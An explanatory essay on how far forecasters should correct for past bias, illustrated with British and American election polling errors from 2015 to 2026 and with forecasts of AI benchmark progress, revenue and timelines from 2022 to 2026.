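Weather forecasters make both kinds of adjustment. In *Bias correction methods*, Cui, Toth and colleagues (2005) corrected the average of a group of model runs and the spread among those runs.

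### Caution as an excuse for doing nothing

A forecaster can always argue that the record is too short, the errors are correlated or conditions have changed, and could use these arguments to justify never correcting anything. Reshef, drawing on Deming's work, warns against this, because dismissing a real change as noise is as much a mistake as reacting to noise.

Uncertainty about a bias is usually a reason to make a smaller correction rather than none. The builder's average error of three weeks over four projects is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. An unbiased builder would have an average at least that far from zero about 23% of the time, so the average is not statistically significant. But if other builders' records show that biases of three weeks are common, the best correction is still 1.8 weeks.

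Forecasters who say that the record is too short to justify a correction should be able to say how long it would need to be. If the suspected bias is three weeks and the standard deviation is five weeks, full correction starts to help after three independent projects, so a forecaster who still refuses to correct after twenty needs a reason other than the length of the record.

The best factor depends only on how many standard errors the true bias is from zero. If that number is z, the factor is z²/(1 + z²):

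| Size of the true bias, in standard errors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best factor | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Forecasters should correct by nearly all of the average error when the bias is large, the noise is small or the record is long. A builder whose errors have a three-week bias and a standard deviation of five weeks should correct by 90% of the average error after 25 independent projects. If the standard deviation were one week, the same correction would be right after a single project.

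The right size of correction varied widely in Jewson and Hawkins's climate examples. For UK temperature, they estimated that forecasters should use 80% to 100% of the predicted change if the 15 climate models' errors were independent, but only 50% to 80% if the errors had a correlation of 0.75. The share rose for later years because the predicted warming grew faster than its uncertainty. For winter rainfall, with the same correlation, they estimated that forecasters should use roughly half the predicted change even at long range. Until about 2050, they estimated, a forecast of no change would be more accurate than the models' average.

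A prior that is too narrow can also make too small a correction look justified. Suppose the builder is so confident of being unbiased that they set τ to half a week. After 100 projects that averaged three weeks late, the formula would correct for only half of the delay. But under the builder's own assumptions, an average that large is more than four standard deviations from zero. The builder should replace the prior, preferably with one based on other builders' records.

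## Election polls after repeated misses in one direction

After repeated misses in the same direction, most pollsters change how they choose and weight their respondents. British pollsters did so after the general election of 2015, and American pollsters after 2016 and 2020. In both countries, the polls for a later election had a large error in the opposite direction.

### Britain in 2015 and 2017

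The final polls before the 2015 UK general election had the Conservatives and Labour level at about 34% each, but the Conservatives won by about 6.5 points. The polling industry commissioned an inquiry, led by the survey methodologist Patrick Sturgis, which blamed unrepresentative samples. Pollsters had reached too many Labour voters and too few Conservatives, and their weighting hadn't corrected this. The inquiry found little sign that mistakes about turnout were responsible.

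Several firms still changed how they estimated turnout. Pollsters had mostly relied on asking people how likely they were to vote, but ICM and ComRes began estimating turnout from characteristics such as age and social class, based on who had voted in earlier elections. Their models gave less weight to young and poorer people, who had voted less in the past and favoured Labour. This moved the figures towards the Conservatives, so it would have improved the 2015 polls whatever had caused the error.

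In 2017 the final polls were about right on the Conservative share but put Labour, which won 41%, near 36%. The firms using the new turnout models did worst.

| Final poll, 2017 | How the firm estimated turnout | Conservative lead | Error in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | Mainly from demographic patterns | 12 | −9.5 |
| ComRes | Mainly from demographic patterns | 10 | −7.5 |
| Survation | Mainly from what respondents said | 1 | +1.5 |
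| Result | | 2.5 | |

Some firms had also improved their samples, for example by recruiting more people with little interest in politics. If a better sample had already removed the bias, a turnout model meant to fix the same bias corrected for it a second time. Researchers disagree about whether young people voted in unusual numbers in 2017, but double correction could explain much of the polling error either way.

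### American polls from 2016 to 2024

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) set up a task force to examine the 2024 polls. Its 2025 report, *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues), compared polls from the last two weeks of each campaign with the results. The table shows the average error in the Democratic lead. A negative number means the polls were too favourable to Democrats, though AAPOR uses the opposite sign.

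| Year | All offices | National presidential polls | State presidential polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −3.1 | −1.0 | −3.3 |
| 2018 | −0.1 | | |
| 2020 | −4.6 | −3.7 | −4.0 |
| 2022 | +0.6 | | |
| 2024 | −2.7 | −2.5 | −2.6 |

After the second of these misses, Pew Research Center (2021) called the consistency of the errors "undeniable". But by chance alone, the errors in three elections would all fall on the same side a quarter of the time. In AAPOR's record, which begins in the 1930s, polls have underestimated each party about equally often.

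The polls had almost no directional error in the two midterm elections. Pasek and colleagues suggest that midterm electorates are easier to predict because fewer marginal voters take part. Donald Trump was also on the ballot in all three presidential elections, and they were unsure whether the bias would continue without him. A forecaster preparing for 2026 therefore had to choose between the average error over all five elections, which was −2.0 points, and the average over the two midterms, which was +0.25.

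### How pollsters weight by past vote and party

Pollsters first tried to correct the error by weighting by education. Most polls in 2016 had too many college graduates, who are more likely both to answer surveys and to vote for Democrats, according to *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science*. Good Authority's *pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* reports that just over half of national polls weighted by education late in the 2016 campaign, and 83% did in 2024. Polls had another large miss between those campaigns, in 2020, so education wasn't the whole problem.

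Pollsters then turned to political weighting. About a quarter of national polls weighted by past vote or party in 2016, and almost 70% did by 2024, according to Kennedy's (2026) Pew report, *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote*.

To weight by past vote, a pollster asks respondents how they voted at the last election and compares their answers with the official result. Each group then gets a weight equal to its target share divided by its share of the sample. Suppose a sample contains only people who voted for Kamala Harris or Trump in 2024, and the target is an even split:

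| Recalled vote in 2024 | Share of sample | Target | Weight | Democratic lead within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 55% | 50% | 0.91 | +95 |
| Trump | 45% | 50% | 1.11 | −80 |

Weighting reduces the Democrats' lead from 16.3 points (0.55 × 95 − 0.45 × 80) to 7.5 points (0.50 × 95 − 0.50 × 80). The effect is large because most people vote for the same party again.

Whether the weighting is right depends on why the sample had so many Harris voters. If Trump voters were refusing to answer, the weights correct the sample. But if Trump voters had lost interest in voting, a sample of likely voters should contain more Harris voters than Trump voters. Suppose the people who turn out had favoured Harris by five points. The true Democratic lead is then 0.525 × 95 − 0.475 × 80 = 11.9 points, and a pollster who forces likely voters to match the even split understates it by 4.4 points.

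Pollsters can avoid this by weighting a sample of all adults to the last election's result before estimating who will vote. The likely voters can then differ politically from the people who voted last time.

Weighting a poll by past vote can also introduce error when respondents misremember how they voted. Suppose the sample is evenly split between Harris and Trump voters, but 5% of the Trump voters have switched to the Democrats and now say they voted for Harris. The sample appears to have 52.5% Harris voters, so the pollster gives them less weight and the remaining Trump voters more. The measured Democratic lead falls from 7.5 points to 2.9. If Harris voters instead claimed to have voted for Trump, the weighting would overstate the Democratic lead.

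Weighting by party works the same way, except that there is no official count of Democrats and Republicans, so the pollster has to take the target from another survey. Strength In Numbers' *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026) describes a poll that weights to the 2024 result and to a three-year average of Pew's figures on party identification. Such an average is steadier than a single year's figure but slower to change. If the Democratic share had been rising by two points a year, the average of the last three annual figures would be two points below the latest one.

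Pew Research Center once argued against political weighting. It still accepts that there are good arguments against the practice, but in its favour cites the steep fall in response rates and the growing partisan difference in who answers (Kennedy 2026, *FAQs about political weighting in polling and its limitations*). Pew has weighted its own panel by party since 2014 and later added past vote, as *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains.

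### Did political weighting help in 2024?

The average absolute error of the polls fell from 5.3 points in 2020 to 3.3 in 2024, when state presidential polls had their smallest error since 1944. The 2024 polls still overstated support for Democrats, but by less than in 2020.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the weighting. AAPOR's task force found smaller errors in polls that weighted by the party respondents named, and sometimes larger errors in polls that weighted by official party registration. The differences were small, and firms that weight by party tend to differ in other ways too. The task force concluded that ideal weighting by past vote could reduce errors considerably, because so few people changed sides between 2020 and 2024. In practice, the results depended on how each firm measured past votes and allowed for changes in the electorate. Kennedy says political weighting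 has made polls "modestly" more accurate, but cites the AAPOR report, so the two findings are not independent.

A single year is also a poor test of any method that moves polls in one direction. When most polls are too favourable to Democrats, any change that shifts them towards Republicans will look like an improvement. For example, Republican polling firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024, but Pasek and colleagues found no such advantage in 2022, when the average poll wasn't too favourable to Democrats.

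The same doubt applies to likely-voter models, the rules pollsters use to estimate who will vote. In 2024 the more accurate firms tended to use several characteristics or official voting records, while the less accurate ones relied on respondents' stated plans. Firms that gave each person a probability of voting also did better than those that sorted people into voters and non-voters. But only 39 of the 86 firms the task force approached completed its questionnaire.

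Most 2024 polls assumed an electorate much like that of 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Joe Biden. The task force thinks this explains a moderate share of the remaining bias.

### Shifting the polls by their past error

Some commentators wanted a simpler correction that would subtract a few points from the Democrats' lead. In August 2026 the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini noted that August polls of Senate races had overstated Democrats by about six points over the previous four election cycles. In *Are the polls overestimating Democrats again?* (2026), G. Elliott Morris tested whether such a record predicts the next error. Morris, who made the 2020 forecast with Gelman, now runs the polling newsletter Strength In Numbers.

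Morris averaged the August polls in each competitive Senate race since 1998 and compared them with the results. For each of 14 cycles, he predicted the polls' bias from their average bias in the previous four. He got the direction right ten times. Coin flips would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

Predictions of polling bias based on earlier cycles missed by a wide margin in 2014 and 2016. In 2014, a forecaster using those cycles would have expected polls to understate Democrats by two points, but they overstated them by seven. Adding two points to the Democrats' lead would have produced an error of nine points. In 2016, the same method would have predicted no bias, but the polls were nearly six points too favourable to Democrats.

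Morris also fitted a line to the 14 cycles. Each point of past bias was associated with 0.57 points of bias in the next cycle, with a standard error of 0.38. He concluded that past bias narrows the expected range for the next one "by essentially nothing". That fairly describes the scatter, but the slope is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.4, which is compatible with both no persistence and complete persistence. As a best guess, 0.57 would support correcting for about half of the past bias in August polls.

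Two things weaken the case for adjusting polls for past misses. August polls differ from the result partly because voters change their minds later, which isn't a polling error. Morris also found that errors in the final polls persisted even less from one election to the next. Past errors suggested that the final 2022 polls would overstate Democrats by three points, but they slightly overstated Republicans.

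AAPOR's figures for presidential polls allow a similar check on final polls. Suppose a forecaster had added all or half of the polling error from the previous presidential election to the Democratic lead in each of the six elections from 2004 to 2024.

| Correction | Mean squared error, national polls | Mean squared error, state polls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Half of the last error | 5.9 | 5.3 |
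| All of the last error | 9.6 | 7.1 |

Adding the whole error would have made both state and national polls less accurate. Adding half would have improved state polls and made national polls slightly worse, though six elections are too few to show whether adding half is better than adding nothing. Pollsters were also changing their methods throughout, so the forecaster would have been correcting partly for problems that the firms had already tried to fix.

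### A correction based on who answers

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, proposes a correction for one particular cause of error. It uses an equation from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

Share in the sample − true share = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between supporting a candidate and answering the survey, f is the fraction of the voting population that answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the vote, which is about 0.5 in a close race. (The error has the opposite sign to the one used elsewhere here.)

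Even a tiny correlation can produce a large error. The Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of 60,000 Americans, interviewed 2,503 people in Pennsylvania in 2024, where about 7 million voted, so the middle term of the equation is about 53. With a correlation of −0.0044, Chooi's average for Trump across the states, the equation gives −0.0044 × 53 × 0.5 = −0.12, which means the sample would understate Trump's share by 12 points. Chooi calculates that the Pennsylvania sample was no more accurate than a random sample of about 18 voters.

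Chooi estimated ρ from the 2016 edition of the survey and used it, along with turnout from the 2016 election, to correct the 2024 sample. The root mean squared error in Trump's vote share across states fell from 13 points to 5.

A forecaster could have calculated this correction before the 2024 election, but Chooi tested it afterwards, when it was already known that polls had understated Trump again. A forecaster in October 2024 would have had to decide whether to trust the 2016 figure or use the 2020 or 2022 surveys instead. Chooi acknowledges that the correction worked because the response bias was similar in 2016 and 2024, and that the bias may change. A stricter test would be to publish corrected estimates before an election, as Isakov and Kuriwaki, whom Chooi cites, did in 2020.

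The uncorrected sample was also unusually poor. Chooi used it without its final weights, because the survey's staff calculate those after the election, whereas ordinary pollsters weight their samples before publishing. Their state polls in 2024 missed the margin between the candidates by only 3.0 points on average, and a five-point error in one candidate's share can mean an error of up to ten points in the margin. The correction improved a bad sample, but there is no evidence here that it would improve a published poll.

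### The 2026 midterms

The polls for the 2026 midterms understated Democrats, although many people had expected them to understate Republicans again. Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026) quotes the journalist Marc Novicoff, who describes Democratic voters seeing good poll numbers and preparing for disappointment.

The final polling average from Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's site, had Democrats winning the national vote for the House of Representatives by 8.9 points, according to *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026). On 10 November, with more than 116 million votes counted, they led by 13.5 points in the Cook Political Report's tally, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026). The average therefore underestimated the Democrats' margin by 4.6 points, though this count is unofficial and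 later votes may change the error slightly. The polls had pointed to about 235 Democratic seats, but by 22 November the party had won at least 258, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority* (2026).

The size of the 2026 polling miss depends on the measure. Kellner (2026), in *Where America’s pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, calls the national error the largest at any presidential or midterm election this century. The pollster Lakshya Jain, quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Missed the Blue Tsunami* (2026), says the miss was larger than in 2016 and close to that of 2020. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, includes individual races as well as the national vote and finds an average error of +3.5 points. The typical miss since 1998 was 2.8 points in either direction, and 2026 ranks fourth, behind 2020, 1998 and 2016.

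The errors were nearly the same for the Senate, the House and governors, at 3.2 or 3.3 points. Democrats beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, by almost ten points in Georgia and about nine in Texas and North Carolina. The polls missed in the same direction in too many races to blame small samples.

### Did pollsters overcorrect?

Rothschild raises the possibility that pollsters may have adjusted for a shortage of Republicans in their samples that no longer existed, and the timing and direction of the error both fit. The Washington Post had warned in October that polls calibrated to the 2024 electorate could understate Democrats if Trump's voters stayed at home. In September, Morris had given a similar warning about political weighting.

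Keeter (2026) reports in Pew's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that Democrats were more willing to answer surveys that year. They were also more eager to vote. Pollsters needed to remove the first effect and keep the second, but weighting likely voters to match the 2024 result removes both. In the earlier example, that mistake alone produced an error of 4.4 points.

Morris's data suggest that past-vote weighting doesn't have to cause this error. The Strength In Numbers poll weights all adults to the 2024 result, which Trump won by 1.5 points in the two-party vote. Among respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris had won by 5.2 points. Her margin was about five points in the Voter Poll, a survey of people who did vote.

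| Group | Support for Democrats and Republicans, people who would "definitely" vote | Support in the Voter Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for Trump in 2024 | 9% to 89% | 7% to 91% |
| Voted for Harris in 2024 | 97% to 2% | 97% to 2% |
| Didn't vote in 2024 | 70% to 22% | 71% to 25% |

In September and October, these definite voters favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the 14 points Morris projected for the final result. If the weighting had pushed the sample too far towards Republicans, the lead should have been too small.

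The comparison is weaker evidence about memory, because both surveys rely on what people say about their 2024 vote. If some Trump voters now claim to have voted for Harris, both surveys could contain the same error. The 15.2-point lead is better evidence, because such misremembering would have reduced it. Bad memories may still have distorted other polls. Morris acknowledges that the comparison could also miss Trump voters who had switched sides and were less willing to take surveys.

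### Turnout models and younger voters

Morris attributes most of the 2026 error to likely-voter models. He thinks that good samples contained the right people but pollsters misjudged who would vote, and that the models relying most on past voting history did worst. Morris and Nir (2026) make the same argument in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* and defend weighting by past vote.

There had been signs that the old turnout patterns no longer applied. Likely voters had usually been more Republican than registered voters as a whole, but Strength In Numbers' *Likely voters lean more Democratic for November's midterms* (2026) reported in July that they were now more Democratic. After polls understated Democrats in November 2025, RealClearPolling's *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* (2025) had warned that samples designed for 2024 wouldn't work in elections without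 Trump.

Even so, the evidence for the turnout explanation comes largely from one polling operation, and Morris has an interest in defending a weighting method he uses. His final poll had Democrats ahead by 12 points, which was too low but closer than the average. A better test would recalculate many firms' polls from the raw answers, with and without each poll's turnout model, and then with and without past-vote weights.

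Kellner, a former president of the polling firm YouGov, blames the samples instead. A New York Times analysis of 25,000 voters found that Democrats won people under 30 by 41 points, but polls that published figures by age showed a lead of about 20. Kellner thinks this gap accounts for about half of the national error, which is consistent with under-30s being about 12% of voters. He attributes most of the rest to Black and Asian voters. Democrats led by 80 points among Black voters and 30 among Asian voters, compared with about 65 and 20 in the polls.

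These gaps don't rule out a turnout error. If a model wrongly excludes enthusiastic young Democrats, the young people who remain in the poll will look too Republican. Figures for small groups are also unreliable. In 2024 the polls mostly agreed on the overall margin but differed widely on how particular groups would vote.

Turnout models are therefore the best-supported explanation, but pollsters may still have overcorrected. A firm could have done so without using past-vote weights, by making its turnout model more favourable to Republicans after 2024. Firms could now make the opposite mistake. Asking people whether they will definitely vote worked well in 2026, but polls that relied on such answers were less accurate than others in 2024.

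### What a forecaster could have done in October 2026

A forecaster using AAPOR's five elections from 2016 to 2024 would have found an average error of −2.0 points, about two standard errors from zero. Subtracting two points from the Democrats' lead to correct for this would have increased the error in the House vote from +4.6 to +6.6 points. A smaller correction would have added less error, and a forecaster who used only the midterms would have made almost no correction.

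The two-point correction was still defensible. If a typical miss is 2.8 points and errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 3.5. Morris's average error of +3.5 was only about twice as likely under a forecast with no correction as under one that subtracted two points, which is modest evidence against the correction. With or without the correction, the forecaster needed an interval wide enough to include a polling error of several points in each direction.

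Adding Morris's figure for 2026 changes the average error since 2016 to −1.1 points. This is less than one standard error from zero, so a forecaster preparing for 2028 has much less reason to shift the polls towards Republicans.

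## Forecasts of AI progress, 2022 to 2026

Errors in forecasts of AI have been more consistent in direction than polling errors, which have changed direction from one election to the next. Since 2022, most forecasts of how well AI systems would do on difficult tests have been too low. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have a more mixed record.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change and nuclear war. The 169 participants were experts in these subjects or superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reviews the first 38 questions to resolve.

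The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the AI results that occurred. The first three results are scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
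| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the first three rows show the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, unbiased forecasts would average about 50% over many such questions. Here the experts averaged 30% and the superforecasters 12%.

The Olympiad result is weaker evidence. Participants forecast the year when AI would win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if AI succeeded early. Lehmann showed that including questions that resolve early makes forecasts look too low.

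The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 per kilogram from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least 30 times the actual amount. Moving every technology forecast earlier would therefore have made the climate forecasts worse.

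Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were less accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no good evidence that the median beat the rule.

### Forecasts made in 2025

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

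The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Some of the forecasts concern time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and a model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time.

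| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
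| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| When AI will solve a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd expected more progress on FrontierMath than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

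Early resolution probably also makes the errors in Todd's review look more one-sided than they are, because the review appeared in October and three of these questions had deadlines at the end of the year. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. But early resolution doesn't explain away an error as large as the one for FrontierMath.

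Some of the surprises also rest on very little data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test had only 15 problems, according to a comment on the report, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the experts expected about two for 2026.

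### Forecasts that were close or too high

Another group did much better on forecasts for 2025. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, and the research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.10 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
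| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | −1.4 points |

Four of the five benchmark forecasts were too low, but two of those were almost exactly right. If forecasts were unbiased and independent, at least four of five errors would fall on the same side 38% of the time.

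This group badly underestimated revenue, even though they were unusually bullish about AI and were forecasting only about a year ahead, which left less time for a wrong growth rate to compound. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI notes that the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But revenue grew almost fivefold, so tripling the correct figure would still have produced a forecast that was too low, at $19.2 billion.

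*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, so that a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. They later raised this figure to about 75%, and Todd cites a more recent estimate of 70% to 90%.

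The errors varied by subject. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. According to Todd, *AI 2027* described the most likely path and its authors' median dates were later, so progress somewhat slower than the scenario isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

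Forecasts of economy-wide effects were not too low. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Some political forecasts have been too bold. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete with each other.

Benchmarks may also overstate how useful AI is at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used other benchmark scores to estimate that the best model had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes that Naam took from OpenAI's data on its own staff's work. The comparison is rough, because real work may include tasks that no model could complete, and OpenAI's data may not apply to Anthropic's models. But a forecaster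 who correctly predicted the benchmark could still have greatly overestimated what AI would do in an office.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd says the errors arose because AI began improving faster in 2024 and it was unclear in early 2025 whether this would last. Todd therefore often forecast halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar compromise when forecasting the length of software task that the best model could complete about half the time. That length was five hours in January 2026. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 in case the recent trend was faster (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Doubling every four months would have given 40 hours.

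The next model reached about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, and other AI agents had completed software projects that would take people weeks.

Averaging the two trends may have been reasonable at the time, because giving partial weight to a trend with only a year of data is a form of shrinkage. The error became predictable only as evidence for the faster trend accumulated.

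Todd's second reason is a clearer mistake. Todd treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as comparable to one from 2% to 4%. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, so the comparable rise is from 10% to about 20%.

The scale can matter a lot, as it does for FrontierMath. The best score was 2% when AI Digest's survey opened and 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The table takes the growth from each of these scores to the end of 2025 and extends it another nine months, to September 2026.

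| Score at the end of 2024 | Extended in percentage points | Extended in log odds | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 24% | 53% | 55% | 94% |

Using log odds brings the forecast close to the outcome if the starting score is 2%, but it makes little difference if the starting score is 24%. A forecaster would have had to choose both the right scale and the right starting point.

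The right scale for time horizons is uncertain too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were not much harder than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted to data that include the easier stretch could overestimate later growth.

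Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting both problems at the end of 2025. That is encouraging, but it is one person's account of a few forecasts. AI also kept improving quickly, so almost any change in the right direction would have helped, as with political weighting in the 2024 polls.

### How forecasters revised their views in 2026

LEAP's panellists raised their expectations only slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth survey, from April and May, which repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact by 2040. The question used a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals changed their forecasts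 by no more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

The panel's forecasts of time horizons still seem to have followed the older trend. The best 80% time horizon on record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Greenblatt (2025) estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time is about 210 days over the long run and about 135 days in 2025. If these rates also apply at 80% reliability, the long-run trend gives 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and the 2025 trend gives 5.6.

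Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The panel's starting figure was therefore out of date within weeks, much like the revenue figure in AI Digest's survey.

The experts' longer-range forecast implied even slower progress. They expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon in 2030, but a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 would reach eight hours by about February 2027 even if it doubled every 210 days. The forecast makes sense only if the experts expected growth to slow sharply.

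The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved its model's median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, mostly because of better modelling. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates for automated coding roughly a year and a half earlier, citing faster growth in time horizons (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, their forecasts had barely changed further (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

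METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prompted a much larger revision in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and attributed most of the increase to AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

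All the forecasters at the project now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that such an AI would arrive before 2029.

### How many independent surprises?

The record contains dozens of forecasts that were too low, but far fewer independent surprises. The errors fall roughly into four groups:

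- Language models did better than expected on the tests in the 2022 tournament.
- Progress in maths and coding sped up from 2024, which affected FrontierMath, time horizons, the programming test and the open maths problems.
- AI companies' revenue grew faster than expected.
- METR estimated in late 2026 that AI was already speeding up AI research considerably.

Even these groups are related, since better coding models probably helped revenue grow. Even if they were independent and the forecasts had no bias, all four would fall on the same side one time in eight. The sizes of the errors are stronger evidence that something was wrong with the forecasts, because forecasters had thought several of the outcomes very unlikely. But large errors can also come from overconfidence, so they are weaker evidence about the direction of the next error.

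Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) treats two better-than-expected models as only a modest reason to revise a forecast, because some models will be large jumps by chance. The case for revising became stronger when the next model also beat expectations. But each new model builds on methods used in earlier ones, so three surprises in a row are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

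The revisions in November 2026 add even less independent evidence. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their forecasts in response to METR's report. They were reacting to the same estimate, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

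### Which forecasts to move earlier

A forecaster should move a forecast earlier if it still contains one of the mistakes Todd identified. The simplest check is to work out the growth rate the forecast implies. The panel's eight-hour forecast fails this check because it implies growth well below even the long-run rate. The forecaster should replace that growth rate, since it causes the error, instead of subtracting a fixed number of years from the date.

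The same correction would be wrong for a forecast that already uses the faster trend. Moving the AI Futures Project's November dates earlier because older forecasts were too slow would correct the same error twice, as British pollsters may have done in 2017. The correction would also be wrong for a benchmark close to its maximum. With FrontierMath at 94%, a forecast of the next score can be at most six points too low.

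Forecasters need to track their errors on the economy, politics and everyday work separately from their errors on AI benchmarks. If a forecaster thinks that biases in benchmark and GDP forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 and vary by similar amounts on a comparable scale, they should apply at most a fifth of the benchmark correction to GDP. The forecasts AI Digest collected of public concern about technology were too high, so any upward shift would have increased the error.

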